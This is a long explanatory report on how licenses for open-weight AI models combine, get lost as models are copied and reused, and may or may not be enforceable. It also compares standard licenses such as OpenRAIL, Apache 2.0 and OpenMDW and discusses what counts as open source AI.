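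4. **Find a license for each product.** If several rules demand compatible licenses, the program looks for one license that appears on all the lists of acceptable ones. This catches the case in which every pair agrees but the whole set doesn't. If a conflict remains between licenses that each require the whole work to stay under their own terms, the program picks one of them and reports an error later.
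5. **Check the rights.** The program works out which rights each action needs, then checks whether the licenses grant or withhold them. The answer depends on whether the user plans to keep the result internal, share it or sell it.
6. **Report.** The results are notices, such as a reminder to include a license file, warnings, such as a license that the developer can revoke, or errors, such as a ban on commercial use.

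In one test, Duan and colleagues combined a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL with a Chinese one under GPL-3.0. Both licenses require derivatives to stay under certain open terms, but GPL-3.0 allows combination with AGPL material, so the program assigned the AGPL to the result.

Wang and colleagues took a simpler approach in their study of public code. They compared each component's license with the license of the next component built from it, and found conflicts in 52% of the cases they analyzed. On its own, this check can show that a publisher chose the wrong license but not whether a right one existed, which ModelGo's fourth step tries to find out.

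ModelGo is designed to err on the side of caution. Software licenses often don't define how they apply to models, so the program has an option to apply rules about source code to model weights. It reports fewer problems with that option off. Its output is best read as questions for a lawyer.

The researchers also tried the program on a real project, a family of small language models called SmolLM. One version had been fine-tuned on conversations that Llama 3.1 generated, and its publisher released it under Apache 2.0. The program gave six notices and six warnings for the whole chain but no errors. One warning was that anyone who uses the conversations must respect Llama's use restrictions, which the model cards of the dataset and the fine-tuned model don't mention.

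The program did not flag the model's name, SmolLM-360M-Instruct, although the Llama 3.1 license requires anyone bound by it who distributes such a model to give it a name beginning with "Llama". ModelGo's list of 22 possible reports includes one for the old output ban in Llama 2 and 3, but none for the naming duty that replaced it or for territorial limits. The program also doesn't cover the Llama 4 or Hunyuan licenses, so to run the Toronto example, someone would have to translate both and add new kinds of report. Every custom license with an original clause creates this kind of work, while a standard license needs translating only once.

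Duan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether Llama's license covers SmolLM. On one view, training on Llama's answers amounts to copying its abilities, which could make the new model a derivative. On the other, Llama itself played no part in the training, so its license may not apply. Whether the model is a derivative matters less for clauses that explicitly mention outputs. A person who accepted Meta's license agreed to follow the naming rule in either case, and Tencent's output ban specifically targets models that are not derivatives.

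### What has happened to published research

Alpaca is the best-known example of a release restricted by license terms. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA model on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. They limited Alpaca to academic research, citing LLaMA's noncommercial license, OpenAI's ban on competing models, and their own lack of adequate safety measures.

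They also couldn't simply post the finished model. Meta had given LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved, and a fine-tuned copy would have handed nearly the same weights to everyone. The Stanford group first published its data and training code. Later it released a weight difference, which it made by subtracting each of LLaMA's parameters from the corresponding parameter in Alpaca:

difference = Alpaca − LLaMA

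Anyone who already had LLaMA could add the weight difference to it and recover Alpaca, but the difference alone was useless as a model. Vicuna, a chatbot from another academic group, first came out in the same form, and its developers later switched to publishing complete weights.

This workaround added a step for users and officially excluded people without LLaMA. But LLaMA's weights had leaked online within days of their release, so the workaround probably stopped few people who were determined to use Alpaca. Meta's limits on sharing LLaMA would have forced the same workaround even if the Stanford group had written all 52,000 examples by hand, so it was not the result of a conflict between two licenses.

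Projects that reused Alpaca did not always keep its restrictions. Duan and colleagues describe MixLoRA, whose developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on a cleaned version of the Alpaca data. The data has a noncommercial license and Llama 2 has Meta's custom license, but MixLoRA's license is Apache 2.0.

Other researchers have published safety tools without visible difficulty. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and answers, along with its training data, even though GPT-4 wrote and labeled part of it. People also freely share copies of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, with the Llama 3.1 license attached. Anyone who fine-tunes it must follow Meta's terms on derivatives, but those terms allow publication and involve only one developer.

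There seems to be no well-documented case of developers delaying or abandoning a safety tool because two models' licenses conflicted, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A group that reads Tencent's output ban while planning its tool will probably leave Hunyuan out, as the researchers mentioned earlier did with models whose terms didn't suit them. The group will still publish a classifier, and unless its documentation explains the choice, users won't know that the classifier was built without any of Hunyuan's harmful answers.

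## Once a model has been copied and modified, can anyone trace its terms and enforce them?

Many people never see the original terms of the model they use, because they download a copy that someone else has modified and relabeled. Developers try to prevent this with flow-down clauses, which require anyone who shares a model to pass on its terms. Whether these clauses work depends on how many people follow them and what developers can do about those who don't.

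### How an auditor traces a license

An auditor who wants to know which terms apply to a program on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, can work backward from the code. The code usually loads a model by its full Hugging Face name. The model's page may name its base model and training datasets, each with its own page and perhaps its own license label. The auditor can then compare the labels along the whole chain, from dataset to model to program.

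A model's terms often can't be traced back very far. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 listed their training data, and 29.6% listed a base model.

The license label in a model's metadata can also be wrong. OpenMDW (2026), the project behind the license of that name, looked for every model released under it and found a mismatch in OpenSeek-Small-v1, a language model from the Chinese research institute BAAI. The repository's license file contained OpenMDW, but its metadata had at times named a different license. Two auditors could therefore record different terms for the same model if one read the metadata and the other read the license file. The file seems the better guide because it contains the actual permission.

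Dates also matter because a license can change. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Dolma dataset first had an ImpACT license, which restricts use. Its publisher later switched to a standard license without such restrictions, which allowed the OLMo models trained on Dolma to use Apache 2.0. Someone who compared OLMo's license with an old copy of Dolma's would wrongly see a conflict.

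An accurate license label can still leave a legal question open. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into numbers so that programs can compare their meaning. The model is labeled Apache 2.0, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no license and three have share-alike terms, which require adaptations to keep the same conditions. It is unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, so the Apache label may be correct. But the developers of the 1,656 GitHub programs that use the model can't tell from the label that the question exists.

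### Licenses dropped between model and program

The Queen's University group behind both of these papers had already published a larger audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, in 2025. It collected metadata for 1.6 million models, but its best-known result comes from a much smaller sample. The researchers chose 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, searched GitHub for the models' names, and kept only Python code that loaded one of them. This left 6,999 models and 362,424 links between a model and a repository that both had known licenses.

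The researchers sorted the licenses into categories, such as permissive, noncommercial and machine learning licenses (which include OpenRAIL and Llama's). They used a table of rules to check whether each program's license was compatible with its model's. The licenses conflicted in 35.5% of the links between models and programs. About 85% of these conflicts involved a model with a machine learning license and a program with a permissive one.

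The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. Two existing compatibility tables gave conflict rates of only 1.1% and 3.2%. Those rates are probably too low, because the tables were designed for ordinary software and miss most of the conditions in AI licenses. But 35.5% probably overstates how often licenses are broken. Many programs contain no part of the model, only a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs. A programmer who publishes such code under the MIT license has not passed on a copy of the model, and flow-down clauses mostly apply to people who do. Still, a user who reads only the program's license won't learn that the model has other terms.

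In *Don't Trust the Label*, published in July 2026, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each made up of one dataset, one model trained on it and one program that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared license. Among the 87,639 chains with a license at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one category of license along the way.

Permissive licenses remained in place from dataset to program in 95.1% of cases, compared with less than 7% for every category with stronger conditions. Machine learning licenses remained in place in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model, but only 4.2% of those from model to program. For example, 321 programs with a declared license use StarCoder, a code-writing model whose license restricts how it can be used, and 314 of them don't have a license with use restrictions.

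In the 2025 audit, machine learning licenses carried over from model to program 0.4% of the time. The 2026 study's figure is ten times higher, but that study included only models that declare their training data. It also counted each chain from dataset to model to program, so a program whose model has ten declared datasets can appear ten times. The difference therefore doesn't show that programmers became more careful.

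In the 2025 audit, programmers chose licenses almost as if the model's license made no difference to them. Of the licenses that the researchers detected in GitHub repositories, 90.6% were permissive and 0.2% were machine learning licenses. If programmers had ignored the model's license, permissive model licenses would have appeared to survive about 91% of the time and machine learning licenses about 0.2% of the time. The actual survival rates were 91.9% and 0.4%.

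### Simple licenses get lost too

MIT and Apache 2.0 impose few conditions. Anyone who passes the work on must include the license text and keep the copyright notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether this happens under three common permissive licenses, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause.

| | Number checked | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
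|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Programs on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. The researchers found both the license text and a notice in only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. This is most likely because Hugging Face asks publishers to enter a license as a label on the model's page, while GitHub users expect to find a license file.

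For the few models that had both, the researchers then checked whether the programs that used them included the models' copyright notices. The notice appeared in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. This test has the same weakness as the 2025 audit, since a program that only downloads a model may not be required to include its notice.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that if a model comes without the license text, the license may not cover people who reuse it, leaving them subject to ordinary copyright. That risk looks small for someone who downloads a model directly from its maker. The license's conditions apply to people who receive the work, not to its owner, and a company that had labeled its own model "MIT" would struggle to sue someone who relied on that label. A missing notice matters more when someone other than the maker has uploaded a modified copy, because users may have no other way to tell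 who made the original.

### How much of this is fragmentation?

Replacing every custom license with a standard one would make the loss of terms less serious, but it wouldn't prevent that loss if people fail to pass on the terms of even the simplest standard licenses. Without an Apache 2.0 notice, the next user may not know whom to credit, whereas without Llama's license, they may not know about its use restrictions, its naming rule or Meta's right to end the agreement.

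Conflict counts can also exaggerate how fragmented licensing is. The conflicts that Wang and colleagues found in 52% of their chains include missing licenses and MIT-licensed programs that use Apache 2.0 models, even though developers routinely combine those two licenses. More than four-fifths of the conflicts between programs and models involved only MIT, Apache 2.0 or no license.

In the July 2026 study, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model came from an unlicensed dataset. One of these datasets, a standard collection of labeled images called ImageNet-1K, reaches 1,709 programs through 243 models, 208 of which have a license. A few dataset maintainers could therefore clear up much of the uncertainty by adding licenses, if they hold the necessary rights, but many don't because they collected other people's work.

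Custom licenses make an auditor's job harder. In the July study, Jewitt and colleagues found 765 different license names. They could not classify 495 of them, most of which were custom or ambiguous, so they had to drop 12.2% of their chains.

The study also has some evidence that people handle demanding terms better when they are familiar with the license. Copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require modified versions to stay under the same terms, survived 39.0% of the steps from model to program, compared with 4.2% for machine learning licenses. The researchers note that programmers have had decades of experience with copyleft and software tools for handling it. Copyleft survived only 0.9% of the steps from dataset to model, where that experience helps less.

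### Tools for finding breaches

Software tools can already catch some labeling mistakes. LicenseRec, a tool built for the 2025 audit, found at least one valid license for the program in 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs. For many of the rest, the programmer would have to choose a different model. Wang and colleagues used language models to read license texts and reported 60 of the conflicts they found to developers. By the time they published, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI licenses such as Llama 2's.

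These tools check whether a license was passed on, not whether anyone obeyed it. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Open source projects find violations by scanning code automatically, reviewing it by hand and collecting complaints from users. A scanner can show that a program uses a model whose license bans disinformation, but it can't show what people write with the program. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum where people could report suspected violations, as programmers already do for software licenses.

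A developer can fingerprint a model, for example by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, and then try the prompt on a suspected copy. A developer can also watermark a model's output with a hidden pattern that software can detect. Fingerprinting could help an auditor identify a model whose publisher had removed its original name and license.

Neither method shows why someone used a model. A watermark might show that a certain model wrote a false news story, but if the license bans only intentional deception, the developer would still have to find out who requested the story and why. McDuff and colleagues doubt that academics and small organizations have the resources for this. They expect some developers to train models to fail at forbidden tasks instead, which would also hinder evaluators trying to measure those abilities.

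### Who can sue whom

Suppose a US developer releases an open-weight model under a custom license that bans disinformation and has a flow-down clause. A startup clicks to accept the license, fine-tunes the model, and uploads its version under Apache 2.0 without the original terms. A political consultant downloads that version and uses it to write false stories about a candidate. An independent evaluator works out what happened.

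| Claim | If copyright covers the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer against startup | Copyright and contract | Contract |
| Developer against consultant | Copyright | Probably none |
| Startup against consultant | None, since Apache 2.0 does not ban disinformation | None |
| Candidate against consultant | Defamation or similar law | The same |
| Evaluator against anyone | None | None |

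The developer has its weakest case against the consultant, who did the harm but never agreed to the developer's terms. The developer would therefore have to rely on copyright. If copyright covers the developer's weights, the consultant copied them without a valid license, because the startup had no authority to offer them under Apache 2.0.

Even then, the disinformation itself might not count as infringement. Henderson and Lemley explain that US courts let a copyright owner sue for infringement over a broken license term only if the term is tied to a right that copyright gives, such as control over copying. The owner can enforce other terms only as a contract. A ban on lying about politicians is much less closely related to copyright than a duty to include the license with every copy.

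The candidate and the evaluator are not parties to the license, so they have no claim under it. People who are harmed by a forbidden use, or who discover one, therefore depend on the developer to act. The evaluator can publish her findings or send them to the developer, but she can't make the developer enforce the license.

If the startup had accepted an indemnity clause like Meta's and the candidate sued the developer, the developer could try to recover its costs from the startup. The clause wouldn't help the candidate or bind the consultant, who never accepted the license. It could also worry a safety researcher who publishes a model with its safeguards removed, since she might have to pay for what a stranger does with it.

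The indemnity may also be easier to enforce than the use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley note that US courts are less likely to strike down a promise to pay than a ban on copying. If courts treat an indemnity as a promise to pay, they could enforce the clause that protects the developer but not the restrictions meant to protect the public.

### Are the terms enforceable?

Henderson and Lemley argue that developers probably lack the copyright they would need, since no human writes the weights. Developers choose the data and the method, but the US Copyright Office's reasoning about AI images suggests this is not enough. The Office compares a person who writes a prompt to a client instructing an artist. US law also denies copyright to procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a method for turning inputs into outputs. Chae and colleagues also consider copyright in weights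 unlikely, but they cite Henderson and Lemley for the point, so they don't provide independent support.

Henderson and Lemley also consider ways around the problem. A developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, but most developers collected that data automatically from other people's websites. It could also claim that the model stores works the developer owns, but that argument would help authors who are suing AI companies for storing their books. Copyright probably does cover the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to other software.

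The remaining option is to enforce the terms as a contract, but US courts disagree about whether copyright law allows this. Contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only them. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Another federal appeals court rejected the claim because Genius did not own the lyrics and was trying to control copying through a contract.

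In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed similar claims over copying public posts that X did not own. The judge objected that X would create a private copyright system through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

The ruling in *Genius* adds to Henderson and Lemley's doubts about bans on training competing models, which closely resemble the terms in that case. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable, since they concern what people do with a model rather than whether they copy it. However, Henderson and Lemley expect developers to enforce the bans on competition first, because developers have more to gain from them.

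Two US laws that might have made bypassing safeguards illegal even without a contract forbidding it also look unlikely to help developers. One forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office took the position in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards does not violate it. The other is the main federal law against hacking, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Someone with permission to use a system does not commit a crime under that law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A tester who only uses prompts to get past a model's refusals therefore probably does not violate the hacking law, though a contract may still forbid the bypass.

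*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) takes a more favorable view of contracts. It argues that courts have long let contracts restrict the use of material that copyright doesn't protect, so a company that trains on data marked for research only can be liable for breach whether or not the data is copyrighted. The paper discusses licenses for training data, but its argument would also apply to a startup that clicked to accept a model license. It wouldn't apply to the consultant, who never accepted a license. The paper also treats the power of contracts to restrict such material as settled, although the appeals courts disagree about it.

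The two 2026 audits cite courts that have enforced open source licenses. A US appeals court did so in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a French court awarded substantial damages in 2024 for violations of the GPL, and a court in Milan held that a company had lost its license by ignoring the conditions. All three cases concerned software written by people, so they don't address the objection that nobody wrote the weights. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* cites Henderson and Lemley as finding terms of use more fragile than license conditions, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that either can be enforced. If the weights aren't copyrighted, the developer has no permission to withdraw from someone who breaks the conditions.

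Henderson and Lemley accept that a court might enforce a narrow, specific ban against a user who clearly agreed to it, particularly in regions that follow *ProCD*. But it can be hard to show that a user agreed. They found a Stability AI page on Hugging Face where visitors could use one of the company's Stable Diffusion models without seeing a link to any terms. Even a developer that won might recover little, because it would have trouble proving how much money it lost from the breach.

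### What developers have done about breaches

Developers of hosted models punish some users. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Later that year, it threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. Both cases became public through the press. Henderson and Lemley could not establish how closely companies monitor their users. Without figures on violations and penalties, outsiders can't tell whether a company enforces its rules consistently.

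The clearest attempt at enforcement for an open-weight model came in March 2023, when Meta sent GitHub copyright takedown requests over repositories that hosted the first LLaMA, which had leaked. Some recipients contested the requests, the model kept spreading, and Meta eventually gave up.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms on responsible use. They thought the makers of image generators had perfect test cases, because people had used modified versions of Stable Diffusion to create sexual images of others without their consent, which its license forbids. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued websites that offered such images under California's unfair competition law, so a public authority could act against the harm without owning the model or relying on its license.

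The best-known military dispute also ended without a reported lawsuit. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool from an early Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorized and broke its policy. Better tracing would not have helped much, since the researchers had described the tool in a published paper. They already had the weights, and a US company has little hope of enforcing a license against a foreign army.

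Some of the developers that avoid court are among the largest companies in the world, so cost alone doesn't explain their reluctance. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers fear the precedent. Many of them trained on material from websites whose terms prohibit copying, so a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them. Henderson and Lemley see the same caution in Google, which had not sued the companies reported to be collecting YouTube videos in violation of its terms. If a developer sued and lost, everyone would know that its terms were weak.

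### Do unenforced terms still hold anyone to account?

Developers have cited their terms as a safeguard. In 2024, when a US government agency asked whether open models could harm people's rights and safety, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. The record of enforcement gives little support to the claim that such terms provide accountability. Meta had no reliable way to find out who was violating the policy or to stop them.

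The terms may still influence people who intend to behave well. Henderson and Lemley, like Klyman, expect some corporate users to comply because a lawsuit would be slow and expensive even if they won. They also cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep a contract that no court would enforce. Many machine learning researchers take the terms seriously, and one reportedly left Google over allegations that the company had trained a model on ChatGPT's answers.

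The audits can't confirm or refute this because they cover public code on GitHub, much of it by individuals and small groups, while the companies most likely to obey a license usually keep their code private. Nearly all banks, for example, might follow Llama's terms even if nearly all hobbyists ignore them.

Voluntary compliance with a license helps when the risk comes from a careless company. A bank's lawyers may stop the bank from using a model in a way the license prohibits, even if the law would allow that use. The same caution can stop a university from testing a model's safeguards, and Henderson and Lemley criticize the Llama 3.2 terms for this reason.

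This kind of compliance also gives an auditor little evidence. To hold a company to a restriction, she needs to know that the restriction applied and that the company accepted it and then broke it. She can find the original license on the developer's page, but evidence of acceptance and violation is usually in private records that she has no right to see. If the company got the model from someone who had removed the license, it may never have accepted the restriction at all.

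Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. Laws are open to public debate, and they apply to people who never accepted a license. Defamation and child sexual abuse material are already illegal in many places, whatever a license says. But the US Constitution prevents lawmakers from banning some uses that a developer might want to forbid, such as hate speech.

California's AI Transparency Act combines the two approaches. It requires licenses to include a contract term on marking AI-generated output, which Henderson and Lemley doubt anyone will enforce. But the Act also requires a licensee to stop using the system once the developer has revoked the license. That duty comes from the statute, so it should hold even if copyright doesn't cover the weights. It is less clear whether the duty would apply to someone like the consultant, who took a relabeled copy from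 a third party and never had a license that could be revoked.

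## What have standard licenses achieved?

An auditor who finds a standard license on a model probably already knows the terms, because she has seen the same text on other models. Standardization efforts differ in what they standardize. The OpenRAIL family standardizes lists of forbidden uses, while MIT, Apache 2.0 and the newer OpenMDW have no such lists. Other projects let each developer set the terms but try to standardize the vocabulary, so that words like "open source" and "derivative" mean the same thing across models.

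### Shared lists of forbidden uses

An OpenRAIL license lets anyone use, change and share a model for any purpose not on a list of forbidden uses, provided the list goes with every copy. Other RAIL licenses may add limits such as research use only. McDuff and colleagues call for "standardized customization", a common core of restrictions with room for extra ones. They worry that a growing number of similar licenses will confuse users and weaken the licenses' effect, but they think one list can't suit every model. For example, a translation model that often makes mistakes may be fine for casual use but could be dangerous for medical or legal documents.

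Their online license generator lets a user choose a research-only, proprietary or open license, pick what it covers (a model, source code or an application) and add optional restrictions. Each license gets its own identifier and a record of the template version it came from, so an auditor should be able to recover the exact terms later.

The fixed menu of 25 clauses is most useful to people who combine models. A tool built from eight models under generated open licenses can have at most 25 use restrictions, and its maker can list them by comparing ticked boxes. With custom licenses, a lawyer has to decide whether Meta's ban on malicious code and Tencent's ban on malware cover the same acts.

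The generator's users often chose narrower terms, and research-only licenses were the most popular type, McDuff and colleagues reported in 2025. Under these licenses, a commercial testing firm might not qualify as a researcher, and a filter fine-tuned from the model could not be used in a product. About half of the users changed the selection of clauses, and the rest presumably kept the ten mandatory ones. AMD's video model Hummingbird and Roblox's 3D model Cube have licenses from the generator. The generator has produced 308 licenses, while nearly 79,000 repositories had some license with behavioral-use clauses. The engineering body IEEE has also published a standard for such licenses, which McDuff and colleagues think could make them more consistent.

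OpenRAIL wording can suit safety testers better than Meta's or Tencent's. None of the 22 types of clause in the 2024 study forbids bypassing a model's safeguards, and some clauses apply only to harmful purposes. The malware clause, for example, allows as much testing as Tencent's does. Another clause might help auditors because it forbids people from hiding known dangers of their AI system from end users. A company that kept an evaluator's findings from its customers could breach this clause, though only the model's developer could enforce it.

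The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which wrote the ImpACT licenses, has partly retreated from use restrictions. It moved its Dolma dataset from an ImpACT license to ODC-BY, a standard database license that requires attribution. McDuff and colleagues don't explain why, and the move doesn't show that AI2 has abandoned the ImpACT licenses. But AI2 decided against use restrictions for its prominent OLMo family of models.

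### Moves to MIT and Apache 2.0

Four large developers that have placed behavioral-use restrictions on models now also have major models under standard licenses. DeepSeek, Google, Tencent and Meta produced four of the nine restricted model families that McDuff and colleagues named in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 uses the MIT license, while Google's Gemma 4, Tencent's Hy3 and Meta's Muse Glimmer use Apache 2.0, as most Qwen models already did.

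Some releases have moved away from standard open source licenses. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL license, which restricts use, to an open source license and then back to RAIL. Some Kimi and Mistral models add conditions to the MIT license. IntuitionLabs (2026) compared eight vendors' model families in September 2026 and found that no two had identical licensing. The families may still share many terms, since one family can include models under several licenses, but an evaluator still has to check each model.

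The testing companies in London and Paris face no license obstacles to their experiment when a model is under MIT or Apache 2.0. This is mostly because the terms are permissive, not because they are standard. If every developer adopted the Llama 4 license, the terms would be just as standard, but neither company could run the full experiment without permission. Standard terms mainly save legal work and prevent license conflicts when someone combines models.

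Lawyers disagree about how well software licenses fit models. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that applying the more permissive licenses to models is "fairly straightforward". Dolan of the Linux Foundation thinks a copyright license leaves people unsure of their rights if copyright doesn't cover the weights. That uncertainty seems a small risk for someone testing a model under Apache 2.0, which lets her copy the weights if copyright covers them. If it doesn't, she doesn't need that permission. The license leaves more doubt about other rights, such as the European database right.

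### OpenMDW

OpenMDW is the Linux Foundation's attempt to remove such doubts with a license written for models. The foundation released version 1.0 in 2025 and version 1.1 in May 2026. Companies including Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped develop it, according to TechTarget.

The license covers whatever the publisher provides under it, including the model's architecture, weights, data, documentation and software. It lets people use these materials without restriction under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. Anyone who passes them on must keep the license text and any notices of copyright or origin. The publisher gives no warranty, and users must clear any rights that other people hold in the materials.

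Output restrictions cause a lot of trouble for makers of safety tools. OpenMDW places no restrictions or obligations on using, changing or sharing anything the model produces. MIT and Apache 2.0 probably have the same effect because they don't mention outputs, but a lawyer has to infer that. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, cites commercial providers' output clauses as one reason to address outputs explicitly. If Alibaba, Meta and Tencent had all used OpenMDW, the researcher in Toronto could have trained her classifier on all three models' answers and released it anywhere, under any name and license.

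However, a publisher can't waive someone else's rights. An OpenMDW label on a fine-tuned copy of Llama 4 doesn't cancel Meta's naming rule for people who have accepted Meta's license, and users are still responsible for finding out that the model is based on Llama.

The main standard options compare as follows for someone who tests or builds on a model:

| | OpenRAIL | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
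| Remove the model's refusals | Usually allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Train a filter on the model's answers | Allowed, but use restrictions may carry over | Allowed, though the license doesn't mention outputs | Expressly allowed |
| Publish a modified model | With the use restrictions | With the license, notices and a statement of changes | With the license and notices |
| Sue over the model | Depends on the license | A patent suit ends the patent license | A patent or copyright suit ends all rights |

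The condition on lawsuits is the most disputed part of OpenMDW, and it could affect some auditors. Under version 1.1, people lose all their rights under the license if they file, maintain or voluntarily join a lawsuit claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright. The only exception is for people responding to a similar suit against them. Version 1.0 covered only patent suits.

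Suppose a photographer gets an image model to reproduce her pictures and sues its developer because the weights contain copies of them. The clause ends her license when she files, so she may no longer have permission to run the model and collect more evidence. It might also apply to an independent evaluator who volunteers as her expert witness, depending on how a court reads "voluntarily participate". Someone who only publishes findings keeps their license.

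Fleming (2026), replying to Dolan on the same mailing list, objects that this clause works differently for models than for software. Under other licenses with such a clause, people can inspect the content they receive to see whether it copies their work. Another participant in the *For Approval* thread makes the same point, noting that weights are tables of numbers that an author can't read, so she has to use the model to find out whether her work is in it.

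A reply defending the license points out that the clause applies only to claims about the model materials, not about outputs. That limit would help an author who sues over a single output but not the photographer, whose claim concerns the weights. The reply also notes that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has approved other licenses that end all rights after certain lawsuits. The newer clause doesn't affect models released under version 1.0, which keep their original license text.

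### Who uses OpenMDW?

In August 2026, the OpenMDW project published a census that counted 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers, across 36 areas of AI and science. It left out community copies and converted versions of the same model, which would have inflated the total. But the project has an interest in showing growth, and no independent count seems to exist.

Nvidia accounts for 30 of the 48 groups, and 11 other publishers account for the remaining 18. Dolan's submission 18 days earlier listed only 19 Nvidia models. The difference may reflect new releases or a different way of counting. Other users include the US company Poolside, for its Laguna 2.1 coding models, and ByteDance, for its Seed-X translation models. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* announced the change for a whole existing model family, including the compressed versions.

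Nvidia's promise to use OpenMDW doesn't cover its older models. Its open models page lists Nemotron 3 and Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW but still lists the Isaac GR00T robotics family under Nvidia's own license and Apache 2.0. Dolan told TechTarget he thinks Nvidia wanted a license simple enough that it wouldn't have to answer everyone's questions. He promotes the license, but his explanation fits Nvidia's repeated changes to its guardrail clause.

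Most providers of open source models still use MIT or Apache 2.0, as Dolan acknowledges in *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models*. Fontana sees no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over a license like Apache 2.0, and knew of no plans to use it at Red Hat. Another new standard license, released by China's OpenAtom Foundation in September 2024, mainly covers parameters and weights, according to the foundation's *FOSS Legal*. Each new standard license is another text for auditors to learn, though permissive licenses rarely conflict with each other.

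OpenMDW may not do much to keep terms attached to copied models. According to LexBlog, a publisher only has to put one license file in the repository to meet its main condition. MIT and Apache 2.0 have much the same requirement, yet few models under those licenses come with the full text. Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* adds that publishers can offer the same model under OpenMDW and another license. Users can then choose which terms to follow, but an auditor has one more thing to check.

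### Do permissive licenses give up control over misuse?

A developer who releases a model under the MIT license can't use the license to object when someone runs a disinformation campaign with it. McDuff and colleagues think licenses have a role in limiting such uses because AI changes faster than governments can regulate it, and because some developers want limits where they consider the law too weak. PEReN, a French government center for digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licenses still forbid unethical uses.

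Supporters of permissive licenses can reply that many of the worst uses are illegal anyway, and that developers rarely enforce their restrictions. Those restrictions still take up honest users' time. Fontana finds them hard to interpret even when they are well intended. The ModelGo researchers, who also design licenses, argue that use restrictions spread as people build on each other's models, which makes accidental breaches more likely.

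This reply is weaker for careful companies, which may obey a term even if nobody enforces it. Microsoft has tried a compromise with its Phi models. It releases them under open source licenses, and separate guidance tells users to obey the law and asks them to think carefully about high-risk uses. A bank may follow that advice, while a safety tester can ignore it without breaching a contract.

Nobody seems to have measured how many companies would obey a binding license term that isn't enforced but ignore the same term if it were only advice. Unless many would, a developer that drops its use restrictions gives up little control, and outsiders gain a clear right to test the model. A developer could also keep its restrictions but exempt good-faith safety research, as safe harbor proposals suggest.

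Sometimes the law prevents a developer from using only standard terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires a term on marking AI-generated output, which MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW lack. A developer covered by the Act would have to modify the license or add the term in a separate agreement.

### What counts as open?

Publishers often call any downloadable model "open source", even if its license forbids a long list of uses. In late 2024 the OSI finalized an Open Source AI Definition, partly in response to the spread of behavioral-use clauses. Under the definition, people must be free to use, study, change and share an AI system, and its developers must provide the weights, the code and enough information about how it was built. Developers who can't share the training data must document it in detail.

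Releasing weights under Apache 2.0 is therefore not enough to meet the definition. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the required information about training data. Its report prints the ten points of the older software definition next to this finding, although none of them concerns training data, so even specialists can confuse the two standards.

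In June 2026, ministers from the G7 countries proposed a scale with four levels instead of a single line between open and closed. TechTarget reports a RedMonk survey that rated 68 models on that scale. Of the 40 models that weren't closed, none met either of the two open source levels. Half were "Open Weights AI" and half were "Weights Available AI", the level that can include use restrictions.

Such labels could save an evaluator time. If a model were labeled "Weights Available", she would know to read the terms before planning a test. An open source label would also mean she could get information that no license provides by itself, such as how the developer collected its training data. This would help her judge whether that data included the questions in her benchmark. But the labels don't change anyone's rights, and almost no prominent models currently qualify for the most useful ones.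 Dolan argues that a strict definition would prevent open releases, because developers often can't share their data.

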